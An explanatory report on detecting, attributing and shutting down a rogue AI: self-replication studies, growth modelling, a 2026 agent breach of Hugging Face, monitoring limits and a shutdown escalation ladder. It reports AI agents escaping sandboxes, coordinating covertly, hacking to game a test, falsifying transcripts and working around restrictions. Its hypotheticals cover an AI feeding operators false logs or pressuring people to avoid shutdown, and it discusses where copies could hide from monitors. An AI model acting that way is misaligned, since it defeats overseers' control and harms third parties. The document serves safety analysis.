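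Palisade's researchers made the targets easy to attack. Each server had one simple weakness, no defences, suitable chips and login details where the agent could find them, and the prompt told the agent which server to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. His group's paper is more cautious and says the main bottleneck is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips, which Palisade didn't test.

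Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, studied how an AI-driven worm spreads through a whole network. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Theirs used an open-weight model, small enough to run on one chip, to decide how to attack each machine. They released it 15 times on an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 machines. After seven days, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 percent. Only 44 percent of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but other copies tried again where one had failed.

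This network was also easy to break into, since every machine had at least one exploitable weakness and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers supplied ready-made tools for the copying step, because without them the model kept making mistakes. All the copies in the main experiment shared a pool of chips to save hardware. In a separate test, setting up the model on a newly captured machine with its own chip worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

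The newest results are in Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which looked at cheap household devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reports that GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, could do everything in a simplified test that left out some security steps.

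*Claude团队又搞事*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports that GLM-5.2 had to spread a model with 8 billion parameters to eight machines on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five trials, and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 spread another model rather than itself, as Claude did in Palisade's tests. The spread could continue without GLM-5.2 only if the smaller model could repeat the process. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and say that small models able to copy themselves could follow soon afterwards.

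None of this shows that an AI would try to spread without being told to, because the researchers in all three projects instructed their agents to do so. Even then, some models often declined. GPT-5.4 refused in 56 percent of Palisade's runs. Air and colleagues, however, cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate while managing a group of computers under strain. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the services an agent has to maintain. Copying is a natural way to finish the job in these set-ups, so they don't establish a general drive to survive. But a person can instruct an open-weight model to spread, and it is not difficult to train a copy to stop refusing.

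### A simple model of growth

Suppose that each copy produces new ones at an average rate *c* per day, and that people find and remove copies at a rate *r* per day. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the expected number after *t* days is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^((*c* − *r*)*t*)

The number of copies falls only if *r* is greater than *c*. For a population that doubles every seven days without removal, *c* is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 7, or about 0.099. The seven-day doubling time is illustrative, but it fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that a replicator on household devices might double in a matter of days. The table starts with 100 copies.

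| Removal rate per day | Copies after 30 days | Copies after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,950 | 742,000 |
| 0.05 | 435 | 8,240 |
| 0.099 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.15 | 22 | 1 |

Removing copies at a rate of 0.05 per day prevents more than three-quarters of the growth in the first month, but the population keeps growing. It shrinks only if half of all copies are removed in less time than the population would otherwise take to double. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If companies removed each copy as soon as they detected it, a population that would otherwise double every seven days would still double about every 23 days. However, the 10-day figure describes ordinary intrusions into companies, and few people monitor a television box at all.

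At a removal rate of 0.15, the number of copies falls, but defenders have to keep removing them. Suppose that after 30 days, with 22 copies left, defenders shift their attention elsewhere and the rate drops to 0.05. The population returns to 100 a month later. If they stop removing copies altogether, it returns to 100 in 15 days.

Removing the last copies is also slow. After 90 days at a removal rate of 0.15, the average number left is one. If copies appear and disappear independently at these rates, there is a 29 percent chance that at least one remains at that point, and it takes about 127 days to be 95 percent sure that all of them are gone. If the removal rate then falls to 0.05, a single surviving copy has roughly an even chance of starting a lasting new population, and five survivors together have about a 97 percent chance.

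The constant removal rate is the model's weakest assumption, since some copies are much harder to reach than others. Suppose 90 of the 100 copies are in well-run companies, which remove them at 0.167 per day, and the other 10 are on machines nobody checks. The average removal rate at the start is still 0.15. But if each copy spreads only to the same kind of machine, there are about 207 copies after 30 days instead of 22, and 195 of them are on the unchecked machines. Early success in removing copies would be misleading about how the effort was going.

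Other complications favour the defenders. One software update can remove a weakness from thousands of machines at once, and the supply of machines to infect runs out. Guan and colleagues' worm added machines at a fairly steady rate, not exponentially, and slowed down as it ran out of machines that were easy to infect. Each of the 742,000 copies in the table would need its own A100 chip if it ran Qwen3.6-27B, so a lack of chips would have stopped the doubling long before it reached that number.

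### What worms and botnets show

Computer worms are a partial precedent for an AI that keeps running outside its developer's control. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. A group of companies and researchers took over the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions, so the worm's operators could do little with those machines. But the group couldn't make the owners clean their computers. Ten years later Conficker was still on hundreds of thousands of machines, many of them old and neglected.

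Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In January 2021 police forces from eight countries seized its servers, and that April they used their control of the network to delete the Emotet program from infected computers. Emotet returned that November, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on computers that TrickBot had already infected. The police had removed nearly all the copies, but people who could make and distribute new ones were still free.

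An AI could be harder to suppress than the Conficker worm or the Emotet botnet. Cutting off its instructions made Conficker mostly harmless, but an AI that runs its own model needs no outside instructions. Emotet needed people to bring it back, but any surviving copy of a capable AI might restore the AI, and so might anyone who had kept the weights.

Guan and colleagues add that older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploited was enough to stop them. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. Their AI worm could read public warnings about flaws discovered after its model was trained and use them to attack machines with those flaws. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on such machines. Owners would have less time to patch against such a worm than WannaCry's victims had.

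### Where a large model could hide

The comparison with worms fails because a large AI model needs specialised chips. Conficker could run on almost any Windows computer because it was small and did little. Only a small share of the servers reachable from the internet have the chips a large model needs, as Air and colleagues concede. The companies that own the best chips usually watch them closely because they are so expensive.

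Guan and colleagues' worm could spread to cameras and other weak devices, but these had to send their queries to a captured machine with a good chip. Only five of the 33 machines in the network had such a chip. Defenders could have left the rest with nothing to direct them by disconnecting those five and the computer where the attack began.

Zhou and Freeman tried to get round the shortage by splitting a model across many weak devices. They ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 television boxes, which cost $55 each. The researchers split the model themselves, and it produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about a thousand words an hour.

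They also estimated what a botnet of such devices could do. The real botnet Kimwolf infected more than 2 million devices at its peak, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. If each group of 15 devices ran one copy of the model, the botnet could run about 133,000 copies. According to 华尔街见闻, their combined output would match that of about 40 H100 chips. This is roughly a thousandth of the hardware needed to train a trillion-parameter model in three months. No single switch would turn off all the copies, but they would be slow, and the model would be far weaker than the best.

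For now, a rogue AI would have to give up either concealment or ability. It could think quickly in data centres, but the machines' owners pay for every hour and can disconnect them. It might go unnoticed for years on home computers, though it would do rather little there. This constraint is loosening as small models improve. Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4 in Palisade's test when neither refuses, and Air and colleagues think the Qwen model could run on a high-end consumer graphics chip.

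## Noticing and attributing a loss of control in time

How fast people can remove copies of a rogue AI depends on how soon somebody notices it is out of control. Governments solved this problem for missiles decades ago. Infrared satellites can detect a long-range missile's engines within about a minute of launch, and radars later track the warheads as they come over the horizon. The path of a missile launched from land leads back to one country. It is less certain who launched a missile from a submarine, but few countries have submarines that can fire one.

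Leaders have only minutes to find out whether a warning of a nuclear attack is real. On 9 November 1979 the screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack, because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and stood down within minutes. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles, which were really sunlight on high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he did not expect a real attack to start with only five missiles. No Soviet radar could yet have confirmed that he was right. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off an alert that reached President Yeltsin, although Norway had told Russia about the launch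 in advance.

The officers in Colorado had a second, independent set of sensors that could show whether missiles were in the air. It is harder to tell whether an AI is out of control, because an agent that breaks into a computer may be doing exactly what somebody asked, and its traffic looks much like anyone else's from outside. The developer's own staff are usually best placed to tell, since they know the agent's instructions and can read its logs.

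### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, a large group of its agents escaped the restricted environment that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's computers to try to cheat on the test. The two companies and a team of outside investigators have published enough detail to work out how long most of the response took.

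The first warning signs came about two months earlier. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages on an internal server on 12 May, and by 26 May some had also reached the internet. An OpenAI team saw signs of both around then, but the people who led the response in July didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, describes this as a decision not to interfere or tell anyone senior. OpenAI's account leaves open whether anyone made such a decision or the news got lost. Outside researchers later found that the agents had also hijacked Hugging Face user accounts in May and probed the site for weaknesses, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

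On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test and to the message board, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The alarm worked and people investigated it, but because they were running a hacking test, signs of hacking were easy to explain away.

A week later the agents were using the internal server so heavily that it stopped working. Staff investigated on 5 July and found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. OpenAI had repaired a security hole but had not recognised that its models were looking for holes. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came into use, agents were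 back on the internet.

The break-in at Hugging Face began on Saturday 11 July. About 1,200 agents used the message board that week and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Hugging Face's AI-assisted system for sorting security alerts flagged the intrusion. The company ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, so it must have noticed something on the first day or very soon afterwards.

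The victim therefore noticed much sooner than the developer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI learned of its own agents' role only a week after the event. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether any of its data was affected.

By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC a security tool raised another alert, and at 17:37 staff began stopping the tests. During those five and a half hours the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). An AI that wanted to stop staff from monitoring it might have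 used those credentials first.

| Interval | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Staff first see the message board (late May) to the final stop of the tests (19 July) | Nearly 8 weeks |
| First security alert (27 June) to the final stop of the tests | 22 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face (11 July) to the end of the attack there (13 July) | 2 days |
| Break-in to evidence of whose agents they were (20 July) | 9 days |
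| Alert of 19 July to the first tests stopped | 5.5 hours |
| Alert of 19 July to the shutdown of the last version found (29 July) | 10 days |

OpenAI owned the machines and wanted the models off, but the last interval was still long because the company had to find everything that was using the model. By 20 July it had blocked the hacking test throughout the company and cut most of the research network's connections to the outside. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work with that family of models, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model behind the attack and the models derived from it. Four days later it shut down one more version, which had been getting little traffic.

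The agents controlled other people's computers for several days, but the models directing them ran on OpenAI's chips, so OpenAI could end the incident by stopping its own work. The loss of control lasted only until someone who would stop the agents understood what they were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agrees in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and adds that it might be the last one we get.

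These agents were also unusually easy to notice. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week and knocked out a server that other people needed. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, but the deception was small in scale and aimed at the program that scored the test. OpenAI found little evidence that agents had tried to fool human reviewers. Agents trying to avoid people's attention would presumably have gone unnoticed for longer.

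### Anthropic's disclosures

Sabin reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

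Part of the difficulty here lay with the AI. An agent that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to hide, and its reasoning may contain nothing that looks like a plan to escape. A monitor that searches for bad intentions could miss an escape, so it would have to check where the agent's commands were actually going.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.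 The police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

The false tip did far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face and took much longer to discover, as one would expect if people mostly notice damage. Filling in one web form breaks nothing and sets off no alarm. The first steps of an AI trying to spread could look much more like the false tip than the attack. It might open an account, rent a server and transfer a file. If a population of copies doubled every seven days, it would grow about 2.4-fold in the nine days it took to identify OpenAI's agents, but about 380-fold in 60 days.

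None of Anthropic's cases was a lasting takeover of hardware either. They also include only incidents that somebody eventually detected, so the true average detection time is probably longer.

### Working out who is responsible

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company had already told the police about the attack and knew that an AI system had carried it out. It didn't know which model was responsible, or whether somebody had stripped the safeguards from a commercial model or used an open-weight one.

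The answer came four days later, largely because the agents had been careless. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's staff examined an account on another company's service where the agents had been storing files. They found Hugging Face credentials in it and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to a break-in on its own systems. It had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Each company had part of the evidence, and they had to share it to see that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public the next day.

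Attribution in this case was about as easy as it gets, because both companies are American, both wanted to know the truth, and the party responsible admitted it. A person who deliberately released an AI would have no reason to come forward and could leave traces pointing to somebody else. If the AI were an open-weight model running on a stranger's computer, no developer would have logs to check.

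Investigators may also have trouble getting help from AI. Hugging Face used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. According to Tom's Hardware, these were Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and now advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

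Establishing why the agents attacked took longer than establishing who owned them. When OpenAI (2026) first accepted responsibility, it wrote that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions, and Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion after reconstructing the attack. Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' reasoning, found that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents believed the program would check whether they had got the answers honestly. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, far too much to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often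 unreliable.

In an emergency, an AI's motive is the best guide to what it will do next. An agent trying to pass a test may stop when the test ends, but one trying to keep itself running will not. A defender with only the victim's logs may be unable to tell which kind it faces.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. RAND had already explored something similar in its "Robot Insurgency" exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). RAND ran the exercise four times, each time with participants playing the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The participants faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents and had to assess what it meant for national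 security, discuss the options and recommend a response.

The participants favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If China is attacking, the president might threaten retaliation and withhold what American investigators know. But if the attacker is an AI that nobody controls, the president needs China's help to find copies on Chinese servers, which means sharing that same information. A government that guesses wrong may lose the one partner it needs, or give an enemy time and intelligence.

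Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI really was responsible, because it had already spread so far. That pessimism is weak evidence about real AI systems, since the exercise's designers decided how far the AI had spread. Four runs with people playing officials also cannot show how a real committee would behave. The disagreement over blame is more informative, because it came from the participants themselves. They wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan to be in place before a crisis.

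The radar track that confirms a missile attack also helps to show where the missile came from, but people attacked by an AI may know for days that something is attacking them before they know what it is. If power stations were failing, nine days would be a very long time for a president to wait to find out.

### What faster monitoring could achieve

OpenAI's main change since July has been to make wider use of AI systems that monitor its agents' reasoning. Its models write out their reasoning in steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second model can check these steps and the agent's actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get round a restriction. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but had not switched them on for the tests that led to the attack. It now requires them for all training and evaluations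 in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, can use tools.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, it pages people at any hour. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers, and eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Hugging Face has made a similar change so that serious alerts reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

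The timeline of the attack suggests how much these rules would help. On 19 July, staff who could not rule out a real problem would have paused the tests by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The attack on Hugging Face moved faster at first. Agents obtained their first Hugging Face production credentials at 04:38 on 11 July and had shared them on the message board 26 minutes later. A pause after an hour would have come too late to prevent the sharing, but it would still have ended the attack more than ten hours before the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's computers. Agents in Palisade's tests also needed about an hour to copy a model to a new machine.

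OpenAI says its present monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote very openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident, specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in it, so the claim doesn't show how well they would detect something new. The monitors also depend on models continuing to reason in words that people and other models can follow. And a page only helps if the person who receives it acts, whereas on 27 June people had investigated and still let the test continue.

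*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports a harder test of monitoring, in which Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks and gave its monitoring ten chances to catch each one. The monitoring caught eight attacks all ten times and missed 20 all ten times. If each result had been an independent coin toss, the chance of missing a given attack ten times would have been about 1 in 1,000, and Anthropic would have expected no such attacks among the 40. So the misses had common causes, as they can when several missile interceptors share a design flaw, and running the same monitor again will not catch attacks it cannot recognise. Scribner adds that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

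False alarms also limit what monitoring can do. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a week, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand will produce nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If staff spend up to 30 minutes on each alert, they could need about 500 hours a week. Because fewer than 1 percent of the alerts are real, staff will soon expect every alert to be false.

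The remedy for false alarms in missile warning was to add a second kind of sensor, and in theory that works here too. If a separate check clears 99 percent of the false alerts and keeps 90 percent of the real ones, staff are left with about eight real alerts and ten false ones, which is few enough to investigate properly. But the two checks have to fail for different reasons. A second model that reads the same chain of thought would probably make many of the same mistakes as the first, whereas a tool that records which computers an agent contacts relies on different evidence. Developers could also make false alarms less harmful. Pausing a test by mistake wastes some computing time, while launching missiles by mistake could start a nuclear war, so an AI developer can act on much weaker evidence than a president can.

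### Why no test can catch every harmful program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) also give a mathematical argument that no monitor could be perfect. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, they proved that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people. They use "containment" to mean a guarantee, obtained in advance, that a program will do no harm.

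Their proof builds on the halting problem. Some programs finish, and others run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can always determine which will happen. Suppose such a program, *H*, existed. Then someone could write a program *D* that takes any program as its input and uses *H* to check whether that program would finish when given its own text. *D* then runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When given its own text, *D* would therefore run for ever if it finished, and finish if it ran for ever. This is a contradiction, so *H* cannot exist.

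To extend this to harm, suppose that a procedure called *Harm* could always tell whether a program would hurt people. Take any harmless program *T* and any input *x*, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *x*.
2. When *T* has finished, do something harmful.

The new program does harm if and only if *T* finishes, so applying *Harm* to it would show whether *T* finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so *Harm* cannot exist.

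The proof is correct, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out only a procedure that handles every possible program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. For many individual programs the answer is easy to find, and a developer can choose to run only those. The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle one could run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. But a computer with a terabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 trillion possible states, so this doesn't help in practice.

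The usual reply is that practical monitoring doesn't need the guarantee. The proof doesn't cover a checker that can return "don't know" or one that is sometimes wrong. Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can identify every computer virus without error, but antivirus software has still been useful. Monitoring what an agent does during the next half hour, with the ability to stop it, is also much easier than predicting everything the agent might ever do.

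This reply is right about the mathematics, but each way around the proof has a drawback. A developer that refused to run anything it couldn't prove safe would have to switch off every large model in use today, because nobody can prove that any of them is safe. A developer that tolerates errors has to find out how many its monitors make against an AI that is trying to hide. Anyone who waits for harmful actions may recognise them too late. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff could see the agents' activity but didn't understand where it was leading.

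## Shutting down a located AI: access, servers, network and power

Once people know where a rogue AI is running, they have a large advantage over it, because it needs electricity to run and a network connection to affect anything outside the building. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial": "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks local measures could be enough for the kind of incident seen so far, though doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

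The attack on Hugging Face mostly supports Vermeer, because OpenAI could stop agents that ran on its own chips. But the company took ten days to find and shut down the last version of the model, even though nothing resisted. Scribner points out that the most powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. The cable in Vermeer's example is easy to unplug, but somebody has to know which cables matter and be willing to unplug them.

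### The escalation ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), arranges the possible responses on a ladder of six rungs, starting with the cheapest and most precise. It covers only the United States and the data centres where finished models run, which are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those where developers train models. The table lists who would have to act on each rung and the effects and costs one would normally expect.

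| Rung | Who acts | What it stops | What it costs others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company using the model | Nothing by itself | Very little |
| 2. Voluntary disconnection and revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI's use of accounts and connections that staff know about | Little, unless other work depends on the same accounts |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Every copy on systems the developer controls | All customers of that model lose it |
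| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | Everything running in the building | Other tenants go offline |
| 5. Forced disconnection from the network | Network companies, internet exchanges, the company that runs the building | Contact with the outside, though the AI keeps running | Other tenants are cut off too |
| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Nothing until backup power runs out | Other tenants, and perhaps neighbours on the same line |

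Detection fails if the AI hides what it is doing or if nobody is watching carefully. Revoking credentials fails if the AI holds passwords or accounts that no human knows about, and Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already acquired and used such credentials. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, and replacing all of them would not have closed any account the agents had opened for themselves.

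A developer can shut down a model only on computers the developer controls. Copies on other people's machines keep running, whether the owners licensed the weights, downloaded them or never knew they were there. If a copy is in a data centre, the operator can switch off the server without understanding the AI. But the operator may be unwilling or impossible to reach, or the AI may have taken over the computers used to manage the building. A court can order an unwilling operator to act, but that takes time.

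Cutting off a building's network without the operator's help is hard. Suppose 20 network companies have cables running into the building, and each has a 95 percent chance of disconnecting it within the hour, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 do so is about 36 percent. Even if each had a 99 percent chance, it would be about 82 percent. Internet equipment automatically sends traffic over whatever connection is left, so a single missed cable can keep the AI in contact with the outside. A missed cable is easier to correct than a missed warhead, since officials can call the company again, but the AI can act in the meantime. Colgan and colleagues add that the legal powers for forcing companies to disconnect a site are ill-suited to the job, untested, or both.

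An AI acting to keep itself running can cause several of the six rungs to fail together, so their failures can't be assumed to be independent. If they were independent, and each of the first five failed a third of the time, all five would fail only once in 243 cases. But the AI might persuade or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, take over the systems that would carry out the order, or feed its operators false data so that nobody thinks anything is wrong. Colgan and colleagues therefore regard several failures at once as "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange", rather than as bad luck.

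### An agent on leased machines

In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues are more interested in a moderately capable AI that is running in an identifiable location and that its developer can't turn off.

In their example, a developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm. The firm trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies rent space for their servers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people defending against it.

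The firm doesn't notice because the agent gives it falsified logs. Revoking the agent's credentials doesn't work because it has created more under the firm's own verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list. The developer can't shut down the model because the licence covers what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the modified agent or the machines. Cancelling the licence would leave the server running.

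That leaves the operator of the data centre, which could cut the power to the firm's rented machines without the firm's agreement. This would probably work, but the operator would be cutting off a paying customer, whose logs show nothing wrong, because outsiders complained. If the outsiders were mistaken, the customer might sue, so a cautious operator might well ask for a court order first.

If the operator refused, officials would have to turn to the network companies and finally to the electric utility. The utility supplies the whole building and usually can't cut off one tenant, so every other company there would lose its grid supply too. Some of those companies might be running systems for the hospitals the agent had attacked.

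Switching off the right machines would not undo the break-ins. The stolen passwords would still work, and any programs the agent had left behind would still be running. But nothing would be directing them, unless the agent had already copied itself or had access to another model.

The example depends on quite a few people failing to act. The firm could stop the agent at any time, and once dozens of victims had traced attacks to its address, it would have good reason to stop trusting its own logs. The operator could also compare the firm's account with the traffic leaving the building. Still, people could plausibly see a warning and carry on. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the hacking test continue.

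Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where one would be trivial to build. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the campaigners against superintelligence behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that companies are reluctant to shut down systems that bring in revenue. It claims that companies that caught models planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each case, for example that the model was too incompetent to succeed.

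A company can have less reason to shut down a model than society does. Suppose a one-day shutdown costs the company $100 million, and leaving the model running might cause $10 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay a tenth. The company expects to save money by shutting down only if it thinks the chance of the damage is above 10 percent, but for society the shutdown is worthwhile above 1 percent, leaving aside the inconvenience to customers. If the chance is between 1 and 10 percent, someone outside the company would have to insist on the shutdown.

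### What happens when the grid connection goes

If a government can't get anyone closer to the machines to shut them down, it might try cutting their power. But data centres are designed to keep running through a power cut. Batteries take over at once, and diesel generators usually follow. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, the world's busiest data-centre market, has had several such events.

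On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. The American Public Power Association reports that the resulting faults lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds each. They caused 60 data centres to switch to backup power, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. The data centres had been drawing about 1,500 megawatts in total. Their own equipment made the switch, and the utility did not disconnect any of them. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, warned operators in its *Incident Review* to expect more of these events as data centres multiply.

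A second event of about the same size followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, says data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts disconnected from the grid without warning after a line failed. It was PJM's largest such event. According to Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), a presentation to PJM's operating committee, the customers were back on the grid within 30 minutes.

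Nobody was trying to turn off a data centre in any of these cases, and half an hour barely tests the generators. Gottlieb, in *Data Centers and Outages*, cites Virginia's environmental regulator on a longer cut, when data centres in Loudoun County ran on backup power for several days after a substation fire in the summer of 2025.

Several days of backup power would give an AI far too much time to copy itself elsewhere. If a site had enough diesel for 48 hours and its network connection still worked, an AI there could send a one-terabyte set of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second link more than 200 times before the fuel ran out. The AI might also infer from the switch to generators that people were trying to stop it. Anyone who plans to cut the power should therefore cut the network first, even though the network is lower on the ladder and involves more companies.

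Police could eventually stop the generators by turning back the fuel trucks. But officers who control the gate can usually also go inside and switch off the machines, which is faster and doesn't cut power to the other tenants. Cutting the grid supply is therefore mainly useful where people can't or don't dare enter the building, and the diesel on site then determines how long the shutdown takes.

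Damage to the grid is a smaller obstacle. On 22 July the first data centres to disconnect raised the voltage, which caused others to disconnect. But PJM lost less than 4 percent of its total load and corrected the imbalance within nine minutes. A 50-megawatt data centre would be about 0.05 percent of that total, and a utility could warn PJM before disconnecting it.

Some data centres hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that an infrastructure analysis firm is tracking 12 projects that are meant to generate most of their own power, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. To shut down such a site, officials would have to cut off its gas, and even that might not work quickly. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July 2026, the site ran on diesel. Much of the 10.6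 gigawatts may never be built, since these projects have had trouble with permits and equipment, but they are a reason not to rely on the utility to cut the power.

### Whether an order could arrive in time

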